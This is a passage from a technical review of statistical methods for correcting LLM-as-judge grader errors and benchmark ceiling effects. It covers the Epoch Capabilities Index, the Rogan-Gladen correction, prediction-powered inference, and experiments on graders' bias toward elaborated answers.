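| 50% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 89.4% | 0.45 | 2.3 |

Like lucky guesses, the grader's random mistakes add noise to the score. This noise remains at both ends of the scale, where a perfect grader's scores would hardly vary. If the evaluator has to estimate q1 and q0, dividing by J also magnifies the errors in those estimates.

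Near the ceiling, the score reflects the grader more than the system. At a true accuracy of 98%, a full unit of extra capability raises the expected score by 0.75 points, while one extra point of sensitivity raises it by 0.98 points. Specificity hardly matters there because the system gives so few wrong answers. Near zero accuracy, sensitivity hardly matters, and the score is mostly the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers.

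An analyst who ignores the grader's errors will also underestimate the differences between strong systems. Systems with true accuracies of 95% and 99% are 1.65 units apart. This grader would give them scores of 87% and 89.4%, which are only 0.23 units apart if we treat the verdicts as correct.

### Why an unknown upper limit looks like capability

Wrong answer keys can lower the ceiling even when a program does the marking. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that performance can level off below 100% because of errors in the benchmark. Suppose a system that answers everything correctly would score u. If the score is u times the usual S-curve, then

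**θ − b = log(s / (u − s))**

A single score is compatible with many combinations of limit and capability.

| Upper limit u | Capability behind a score of 50% | Capability behind a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 92% | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 90.5% | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Every entry reproduces its score exactly, with capability measured relative to the items' difficulty. The limit has little effect on the capability estimate for a middling system, but it can change the estimate for a strong one by three units. Testing more systems on the same benchmark does not help determine the limit if nothing else is known about them, because each one adds an unknown capability along with its score. Any limit above the highest score still fits.

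To find the upper limit, an analyst needs other evidence about capability and scores from different parts of the curve. Suppose other benchmarks have placed two systems at capabilities of 3 and 4, and they score 87.6% and 90.3% on this one. A benchmark with a difficulty of 0, a slope of 1 and an upper limit of 92% would produce these scores. So would a benchmark with a difficulty of −4.1, a slope of 0.28 and an upper limit of 100%. Testing a weaker system with a capability of 0 would distinguish the two, because it would score 46% on the first benchmark and 75% on the second. Middling scores help determine a benchmark's difficulty and slope, and the analyst can then see where the high scores stop rising.

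### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index because benchmarks often saturate within months or years, which makes it hard to follow progress for longer. They fit one curve per benchmark, using a system's overall score rather than its answers to individual items:

**score = σ(α(C − D))**

Here σ is the S-curve, C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. An error of δ in a score s becomes an error of δ / (α·s(1 − s)) on this scale. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They minimised the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty on large values.

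This scale's zero point is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model. Its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit in which the difficulties sum to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1, then converts the results to its published scale.

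The equation has no term for the grader, although the original data include a creative-writing benchmark scored with a rubric. If its grader is equally severe to every system on the log-odds scale, the fit will estimate a higher difficulty for the benchmark, and capability estimates won't change. But a grader that favours one system will raise that system's estimated capability, and a grader with fixed error rates will create a floor and a ceiling on scores that the equation does not include.

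An unmodelled ceiling can cause problems in the current version of the index too. Suppose wrong answer keys cap a benchmark's scores at 92%, and a very capable system scores 92% when the curve predicts 99%. If the noise is 10 points at the middle of the curve, Epoch AI's formula gives only 2 points at 99%, so the system's score is 3.5 standard deviations below the prediction. The fit must then lower the system's estimated capability, flatten the benchmark's curve or increase the estimated noise.

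On hard benchmarks, scores can instead be too low to give a reliable estimate of difficulty. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve. Suppose several systems with capabilities near 2.5 all score about 1%. The benchmark's difficulty is 7.1 if its slope is 1 and 4.8 if its slope is 2, but scores this similar give little information about the slope. Scores of exactly zero are even less informative, since they rule out low difficulties but not high ones.

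The S-curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well. A gain from 98% to 99% represents about 17 times as much capability as a gain from 50% to 51% on the S-curve, but the same amount on the straight line. The data therefore provide little support for the exact amplification factors near the ceiling. Both versions still imply that a benchmark cannot distinguish systems well beyond its hardest items.

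### A benchmark as a sensor

In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Ihle and Bynke use the index's equation to calculate how precisely one benchmark score would determine a system's capability. They estimate a benchmark's noise from the differences between actual and predicted scores, then divide it by the slope of the curve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a hypothetical score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

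The amplification rule explains the difference. The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same score error shifts the capability estimate 5.3 times as much at 95%. At 99%, the margin would be about ±19.

Ihle and Bynke warn against relying too heavily on the exact figures, which are based on the assumption that noise is the same all along the curve, when scores tend to vary less near the ends. If the noise shrinks according to Epoch AI's formula, the margin at 95% is about ±1.7. But a consistent grading error may not shrink, so its effect on estimated capability can still grow by the full factor of 5.3.

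The margins of error also leave out any error in the curve itself. The two index values in the example imply a slope of about 0.2. If the true slope were 10% steeper, the estimate for a score of 95% would fall by 1.3 index points, while the estimate for 50% would stay the same. If wrong answer keys capped scores at 97%, the estimate for 95% would rise by about 4.5 points, and the estimate for 50% by only 0.3. Even a small benchmark defect could therefore shift the estimate for a top system by more than the published margin of error.

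### Pooling several benchmarks

A system that has reached the ceiling on one benchmark may still be in the middle of the curve on a harder one. If independent estimates from the two have standard errors of 4 and 1, the most precise weighted average gives the first only 6% of the weight, so a four-point error in it moves the average by 0.24 points. Epoch AI says it added older benchmarks to its index partly because a wider range of difficulties gives more precise estimates. The index now includes a system only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after rescaling, though it then also uses that system's scores outside this range.

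Some uncertainty remains after pooling. In Epoch AI's published estimates, OpenAI's o1 has an index value of 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. For o1-mini, an earlier, less capable model, the interval is 133.0 to 138.0. Both intervals are wider than the 90% interval of about 2.5 points that Ihle and Bynke's margin implies for a single score of 50%. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's intervals include uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, which the sensor example treats as known.

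Pooling also assumes that a single capability number can explain a system's performance on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that this worked fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. A system tested mostly on its best subjects will get too high an estimate. The choice of benchmarks also noticeably affected their estimate of annual progress at the frontier, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units when they repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random.

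Averaging across benchmarks reduces errors as expected only if the errors are independent. If a system has five equally informative scores and a grader overrates it by one unit on one benchmark, the pooled estimate rises by only 0.2 units. If the same grader marks all five benchmarks and overrates the system by one unit on each, the estimate rises by the full unit.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices, Zhu (2026) estimated the capabilities of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The estimates were more precise for the strongest models than for the weakest, with a median standard error of 0.084 in the highest fifth of models by capability and 0.187 in the lowest. Zhu had expected the strongest models to have the least precise estimates because they score near the ceiling on many tests. However, evaluators had tested those models on more benchmarks, which accounted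 for most of the pattern.

Zhu's statistical model cannot account for the loss of information near the ceiling, because it assumes that the noise in a score has the same standard deviation, 0.449, everywhere on the log-odds scale. That corresponds to about 11 percentage points at a score of 50% but only 0.4 points at 99%. The statistical model therefore treats a near-perfect score as just as informative as a middling one on the same benchmark. Zhu acknowledges this and measures saturation separately, counting a benchmark as saturated if at least half of the top tenth of models score within five points of 100%. Three benchmarks met that standard.

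Perfect scores have to be adjusted in this model because their log-odds are infinite. Zhu changes 100% to 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9. Changing it to 99.95% would give 7.6, a difference of 0.7 that comes entirely from the analyst's choice. However, Zhu's main price result hardly changed when the adjustment was half as large.

### Shrinking imprecise estimates

An analyst can also move uncertain capability estimates towards the average for similar systems. Zhu does this in one version of the price study, using

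**adjusted estimate = μ + λ(original estimate − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²)**

Here μ is the average capability of the comparison group, τ² is the variance of true capability within the group, and SE is the standard error of the original estimate. In the main version, the group consists of models that first appeared in the price data in the same month, and τ² is 0.275. An estimate with a typical standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the group average, and one with a standard error of 0.5 keeps 52%. The least precise estimate in the study, with a standard error of 3.3, would keep 2%.

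Shrinkage prevents a few unreliable scores from producing extreme estimates, but the formula assumes that errors average out to zero and do not depend on the system's true capability. Near the ceiling, wrong answer keys and correct answers that the grader misses can lower all the strong systems' scores together. The group average will then be too low, so moving estimates towards it won't correct the bias. Zhu's standard errors also come from the model that treats a score of 99% as no less informative than one of 50%, so the estimate for a system with only near-ceiling scores may shrink too little.

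The choice of comparison group matters too. Zhu used the adjusted estimates to calculate how fast AI prices fell for a given level of capability. The logarithm of the price fell by 0.75 a year when each model's estimate shrank towards the average for its first month in the data, by 0.79 when it shrank towards a trend over time, and by 0.63 when all the estimates shrank towards the same average.

The distances between models depended even more on which benchmarks linked the older and newer ones. Zhu flagged six of the ten linking benchmarks because they behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had been trained on the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But it reduced the estimated price decline from 0.89 to 0.38 a year with the unadjusted capability estimates,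 and from 0.75 to 0.35 with estimates shrunk towards the average for their first month.

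## Studies that correct grader error with trusted labels

Latent class models require graders whose errors are independent. An evaluator with trusted labels can drop that assumption and count a grader's mistakes directly. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction that uses a screening test's error rates to estimate how common a disease is. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as graders.

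### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The evaluator starts by running the grader on a calibration set to estimate q1 and q0. Solving the score equation for true accuracy then gives

**π = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)**

Suppose a grader passes 800 of a system's 1,000 answers. In the calibration set, it passes 90 of the 100 correct answers and rejects 70 of the 100 incorrect ones. The estimates are q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, so the corrected accuracy is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 83.3%.

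The margin of error has to allow for chance in both sets of answers. With n test answers and a calibration set of m1 correct and m0 incorrect answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

**[p(1 − p)/n + π²q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − π)²q0(1 − q0)/m0] / J²**

In the example, the 95% margin is ±9.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 for the raw score. About three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity. Running the grader on unlimited further answers would reduce the margin only to ±8.5 points.

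Lee and colleagues' own interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. Here it runs from 75% to 94%. They set any value outside 0% to 100% to the nearest limit, so a raw score of 92%, which the formula would correct to 103%, would be reported as 100%. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes at most 90% of answers on average, so a raw score of 92% would mean that either chance raised the score or the calibration rates don't apply to this system.

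Evaluators can reduce the margin by choosing the mix of calibration answers. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of incorrect to correct answers of about

**m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))**

They suggest labelling perhaps ten answers of each kind first to get rough values of q1 and q0. In the example, the rule would replace the even split with 140 correct and 60 incorrect answers, for a margin of 8.7 points. But incorrect answers can only be identified by checking, so if the calibration answers come from a system that is right 83% of the time, finding 60 incorrect ones takes about 360 checks.

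### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies between 0% and 100%. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the grader's two kinds of mistakes nearly cancel out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies.

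The next experiment used Chatbot Arena users' votes as the true labels. GPT-4.1-mini judged comparisons involving six models, and a random 10% of the comparisons were used for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias in the win rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

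The effect of the correction on rankings depended on the grader. With Gemini 3 Flash, the raw win rates never put all six models in the right order in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected rates did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw ranking was right in 86 splits and the corrected one in 46, because the noise from the small calibration sets outweighed the reduction in bias. When 40% of the comparisons were used for calibration, the corrected ranking was right in 75 splits and the raw one in 61. The correction can change the order only if error rates differ between models.

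A calibration set also helps with longer scales, where graders' totals alone may not determine a ranking. The evaluator measures how often the grader gives each mark to answers that deserve each other mark, then inverts the resulting table to estimate the true counts. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that bunched its marks in the middle of a six-point scale. Of 1,000 items, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The grader gave that mark to about 312 on average, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265. But the corrected count varied far more from run to run, since a six-point scale has 30 independent error rates to estimate, compared with two for a two-point scale.

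### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the calibration answers only to learn about the grader. If those answers are a random sample of the tested system's output, this wastes information, because the share of them that are correct is already an estimate of the system's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference starts from that share and uses the grader to improve it. The version called PPI++ is

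**π = labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)**

Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen answers and find that 82% are correct. The grader passes 77% of those answers and 80% of the 1,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample was apparently a little worse than the rest, so the estimate should go up. With λ = 0.43, it becomes 82% + 0.43 × (80% − 77%) ≈ 83.3%.

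The value of λ determines how much the grader's verdicts count. With m labelled and n unlabelled answers, the most precise choice is

**λ = n/(n + m) × Jπ(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))**

In practice, the evaluator estimates λ, the weight on the grader's scores, from the data. If the grader performs at chance, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0, so λ is also 0 and the estimate is the accuracy on the trusted labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so its variance grows without limit as the grader approaches chance.

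The table compares the 95% margins, in percentage points, from 200 random labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones for a system with a true accuracy of 83.3%. Plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the earlier version with λ fixed at 1.

| Method | Fair grader (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) | Poor grader (q1 = 0.8, q0 = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| PPI++ | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Plain PPI | 5.6 | 7.6 |
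| Rogan-Gladen | 8.7 | 32 |

With the poor grader, PPI++ is only slightly better than using the labels alone. Rogan-Gladen is worse than the labels alone in both columns.

The ordering of the last three rows holds in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples plain PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. With right-or-wrong verdicts, no standard estimator can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. In the paper's simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when q1 = q0 = 0.6.

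Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. With human votes on 10% of each set of comparisons, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. The graders' verdicts apparently added no precision, since the 41 to 49 human votes in each set would alone give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula.

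Rogan-Gladen has the advantage that the calibration set can contain a different share of correct answers from the test set, as long as q1 and q0 are the same in both. Suppose 25% of the calibration answers and 50% of the test answers are correct, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The grader passes 45% of the calibration set and 60% of the test set. Plain PPI gives 25 + (60 − 45) = 40%, and a smaller λ gives even less. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since evaluators often label a calibration set once and keep using it.

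### Borrowing another system's calibration

Reusing a calibration set becomes risky when its answers came from a different system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why. Suppose an evaluator has labels for system B and wants the accuracy of system A. Applying the PPI++ formula to B's labels and A's verdicts gives

πB + λ(pA − pB)

If the grader has the same error rates on both systems, pA − pB equals J(πA − πB). The formula then gives πA only if λ = 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. An evaluator with A's own labels can give a poor grader little weight, but one with borrowed labels must give a poorer grader more weight. The required λ rises from 1.7 when J is 0.6 to 10 when J is 0.1.

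The same factor multiplies any mismatch between the systems. Let Δq1 and Δq0 be the grader's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B. If the evaluator uses B's error rates to correct A's score, the estimate for A is off by

**(πA × Δq1 − (1 − πA) × Δq0) / JB**

where JB is the grader's J on system B. Suppose A's true accuracy is 80% and the grader's sensitivity is five points lower on A than on B. This lowers A's raw score by four points. After the correction, it lowers the estimate by 6.7 points if JB is 0.6 and by 20 points if JB is 0.2.

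When the correction uses the same error rates for both systems, the estimated difference between them is (pA − pB)/J. Dividing by J enlarges the raw difference but cannot reverse it, so if favouritism has put the wrong system ahead in the raw scores, the correction will put it further ahead.

Fiedler simulated two systems whose true accuracies differed by five points. With J = 0.3 for both, the raw scores would differ by only 1.5 points on average. Borrowed calibration worked when the grader was equally good on both systems, but its bias grew steadily with the difference in J. When J was 0.3 on one system and 0.6 on the other, the borrowed correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals missed the true difference more often. PPI++, which used labels from both systems, had close to the correct coverage throughout.

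### The MMLU-Pro trial

Fiedler then tested the methods on real graders with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded them. The graders saw the reasoning in each answer without the final choice and had to decide whether it led to the right option. The trusted label recorded whether the final choice matched the answer key. Some apparent grader errors may therefore be fair judgments of bad reasoning that happened to end in the right choice.

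A random third of the questions was used for calibration. The borrowed correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established system and Gemma 3 a new one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two systems. The separate Rogan-Gladen correction used twice as many. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

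| Subject | True lead | Raw scores | Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels | Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, the raw scores put Qwen, the weaker system, ahead of Gemma 3, and the borrowed correction more than doubled its lead. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have had good reason to think Qwen was better. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. By the formula above, this mismatch lowers Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 24%, while Gemma 3's true accuracy was 77%.

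With separate labels, the estimate was no longer overconfident, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Mistral Large had a Youden's J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers, and dividing by such a small number made the estimate almost useless.

PPI++ put the right system ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, it estimated a similar lead of 13.7 points, and the interval just included the true value. PPI++ gives a grader this weak a weight (λ) below 0.1 for Gemma 3, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions. Gemma 3 probably did unusually well on those questions. All the results come from one random split, so they can't show whether PPI++ would be wrong on average.

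Fiedler recommends checking J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, before relying on a corrected comparison. Both checks showed clear problems in biology but looked acceptable in mathematics. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the values were 0.64 and 0.67. The two systems were practically tied in mathematics, yet the borrowed correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with Mistral Large and 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B, and neither interval included zero. When systems are this close, even a small mismatch can make one falsely appear better. PPI++ gave leads of less than one point, with intervals that included zero.

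The difference in J can miss the mismatch that matters most, which is a grader being more lenient towards one system than another. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on system B, but a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 on system A. J is 0.6 for both, so the check finds no difference, but borrowing B's error rates overstates A's accuracy by 8.3 points, whatever that accuracy is. Similarly, in engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. These differences partly cancelled in J, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the correction using borrowed error rates was off by almost 20 points.

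Comparing sensitivity (q1) and specificity (q0) separately would have revealed the problem in engineering, where the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero. It would also have revealed a problem in mathematics with Mistral Large, whose sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma 3, with an interval that also excluded zero. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both rates, but measuring them for every system requires labels for every system, which removes much of the saving from sharing a calibration set.

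The law result shows that a raw comparison can be accurate by luck. Mistral Large overestimated both systems by a similar amount, so the errors cancelled. An evaluator without trusted labels couldn't have known that they would.

A grader's error rates can also differ between kinds of answer from the same system. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for groups such as long and short answers, then combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that also lets error rates vary between groups of outputs. Each additional group needs its own trusted labels.

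### What trusted labels cost

An evaluator with trusted labels could skip the grader and report the share of labelled answers that are correct. Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than this with the same number of labels, assuming that grader verdicts are free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be more precise. At 90%, it is more precise only when true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where it agreed with people more often.

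*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using the answer keys as labels. Eight models graded one another, giving 56 pairs of system and grader on each benchmark. Rogan-Gladen needed fewer labels than direct checking for six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Even these counts are biased in favor of using a grader, because they assume that the evaluator can pick the best mix of correct and incorrect answers without labeling extra answers to find them.

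A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how many labels it saved. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that passed everything would have been right almost as often. The best pair was GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which would save about 31% of the labels after correction.

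These comparisons are with Rogan-Gladen. With enough labels, PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone, so it is a safer choice when the evaluator can label a random sample of each system's answers. Choi and colleagues note that with few labels, estimating λ can add substantial uncertainty.

They also tested a way to make direct checking more efficient. The evaluator groups a system's answers by the system's stated confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and weights the groups by size. The stated confidence need not be accurate, because it only determines the groups. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, while simple random sampling would give about 2.8. Checking equal numbers from each group gave 4.6, because most answers fell into a few large groups that got too few checks.

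### Errors in the trusted labels

All these methods treat the trusted labels as true. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree about each answer or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If the labels are wrong, the correction produces the score the labellers would have given, which may also be biased.

Suppose the labellers get 5% of both correct and incorrect answers wrong, independently of the grader. The system's true accuracy is 80%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Measured against the labels, the grader's sensitivity is still 0.89, but its specificity drops to 0.60 because many of the answers labelled incorrect are really correct, and the grader looks wrong when it passes them. With unlimited data, the corrected accuracy and the PPI++ estimate are both 77%, the share of answers that the labellers would mark correct.

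Label errors do more damage when the grader's error rates are measured on one system and used to correct another's score. Suppose the evaluator applies these measured rates to a second system with a true accuracy of 50%, and the grader's real error rates are the same for both systems. The grader passes 60% of the second system's answers, and the correction lowers this to 40%. The labellers would have marked 50% of those answers correct, because their two kinds of error cancel at that accuracy. The Rogan-Gladen correction can therefore handle a change in the share of correct answers only if the labels are accurate.

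When a system answers almost every question correctly, mistakes by even very careful labellers can make it impossible to measure a grader's specificity. If the system is right 98% of the time and the labellers mislabel 2% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones, half of the answers they label incorrect are actually correct. A grader with a true specificity of 0.7 would then appear to have a specificity of 0.4.

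Labellers and graders may also make the same mistakes. If a fluent but wrong answer fools both, it enters the calibration set as a correct answer that the grader rightly passed. The grader's measured error rate is then too low, and the correction leaves the mistake in the score.

People who label AI output differ in severity, as examiners do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed ratings that OpenAI collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Agreement between raters of the same summary was modest, with weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Kappa may exaggerate the disagreement because most raters gave so many 7s. On factual accuracy, raters of the same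 summary gave identical scores 68.5% of the time.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. In a many-facet Rasch model that gave each rater their own thresholds, three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Many summaries had only one rater, and adjusting for differences between raters changed the ranking of the systems.

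Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per answer, with enough overlap among raters to link them all. They contrast the small, temporary groups that often label AI output with the large, experienced pools that testing companies use, where a few unusual raters have little effect.

The adjusted ranking still assumes that the raters were, on average, equally strict towards every system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of the model with a term for the system, so they fit the model separately for each one. Each fit has its own zero point, so the scores can be compared across systems only under this assumption. If the adjusted scores are used as trusted labels, any leniency that all the raters share will also carry over into the estimates of q1 and q0.

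## Experiments that vary how the same answer is presented

Evaluators need trusted labels because they don't know how good the answers are. An experimenter can instead write answers of known quality, then change something that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the wording, the order or the author's name. Xu and colleagues did this to see what their proof about paired verdicts means for real graders.

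### Answers of known quality

Each answer in the main experiment was an overview of the Moon made up of six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. Its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each pool had 30 answers, of which exactly five were entirely true. Half of the answers listed their statements tersely, while the rest added an authoritative-sounding clause with no facts in it to each statement. The experimenters randomly shuffled which answers got these clauses, and discarded any shuffle in which the correlation between elaboration and quality was 0.12 or more in either direction.

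Fifteen language models compared the answers in pairs and chose the one that was "more accurate and complete". They judged every pair in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per pool. Xu and colleagues then ranked the answers using the Bradley-Terry model, with and without terms for elaboration and position. They measured recall, the share of the five entirely true answers that appeared in the top five. A random ranking would average 0.17.

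The correction helped most with five graders that clearly favoured elaboration but could still tell good answers from bad ones.

| Grader | Pools | Recall without correction | Recall with correction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | above 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 | above 0.05 |
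| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | above 0.05 |

The gains range from 0.20 to 0.32, but only the first two are statistically significant. If the correction made no difference, all five pools would still favour the same side one time in 16 (p = 0.06). No result from five pools could reach the usual 0.05 threshold, and three pools are even less informative.

The average gain across the five graders was 0.24 (p = 0.0005). These figures probably overstate the evidence, because the graders judged overlapping sets of pools and Xu and colleagues apparently used the same verdicts to class them as biased. A repeat on a new subject is more convincing. The correction raised Llama's recall from 0.46 to 0.72 (p = 0.006) on ten pools of answers about Python and algorithms.

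Seven of the other graders, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect recall before any correction, so the correction could not improve it. Phi-4's recall rose from 0.86 to 0.92 with the correction, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.93 to 0.87. The weakest grader, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, did no better than a random ranking with or without the correction.

A grader with perfect recall may still be biased. It may favor more elaborate answers, but too weakly to rank an answer with a false statement above an entirely true one. The samples were also small, with three pools for GPT-5.1 and one each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

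The correction assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated, and the experimenters had constructed these pools to make that true. Under the same conditions, a much simpler method, fitting a line to the uncorrected scores against length and ranking the answers by their residuals, gave the same average recall of 0.85 for the five biased graders. Taking a majority vote over both orders left recall at 0.61, because swapping the answers doesn't correct for elaboration.

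The results also cover only one kind of elaboration. In a separate test with equally good answers, GPT-4o mini always preferred authoritative-sounding clauses to terse statements, but graders penalised obvious padding. A correction based on word count would not distinguish authoritative-sounding elaboration from padding.

### The same content in two versions

In the main experiment, each answer had only one version, so the comparisons could not determine c, the grader's taste for elaboration. For a second experiment, Xu and colleagues wrote both a terse and an elaborated version of each set of statements. The two versions have the same quality, which therefore cancels when a grader compares them. With κ again standing for the preference for whichever answer comes first, the log-odds that the elaborated version wins are

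- c + κ when it comes first
- c − κ when it comes second

Suppose a grader picks the elaborated version 88% of the time when it comes first and 73% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so c is 1.5 and κ is 0.5.

To measure how much information the verdicts contain about c, the researchers calculated a profile likelihood. They fixed c at one value, fitted all the other parameters to the verdicts, and recorded the likelihood of the best fit, then repeated this for other values of c. The estimate of c is the value at which this likelihood peaks, but if the likelihood is the same for every value, the verdicts contain no information about c.

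The table shows, in nats, how far the profile rises and falls within one unit of the estimate. A nat is a difference of one in the natural logarithm of the likelihood. One nat means that the verdicts are 2.7 times as probable under the better value of c, and ten nats means that they are about 22,000 times as probable.

| Sets of statements | Verdicts per pool | Separate quality for each version | Shared quality for both versions |
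|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 870 | 0 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0 nats | 172.7 nats |

Both analyses use the same verdicts, from four open-weight graders and 12 pools of each size. They differ only in whether the model includes the fact that the two versions of a set are equally good. When it does (the paired design), 240 verdicts are enough for a useful estimate of c, whereas even 6,320 provide no information about c when it does not (the unpaired design). The largest figures may overstate the evidence, because the model treats every verdict as independent and assumes that elaboration has the same effect on every set of statements.

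A prior still affects the estimate in the paired design, but much less seriously. With 40 sets of statements, a weak prior on quality moved the estimate of c by 0.09 from the value that the verdicts alone imply, and a strong one moved it by 0.66. This is ordinary shrinkage, which decreases as the number of verdicts grows.

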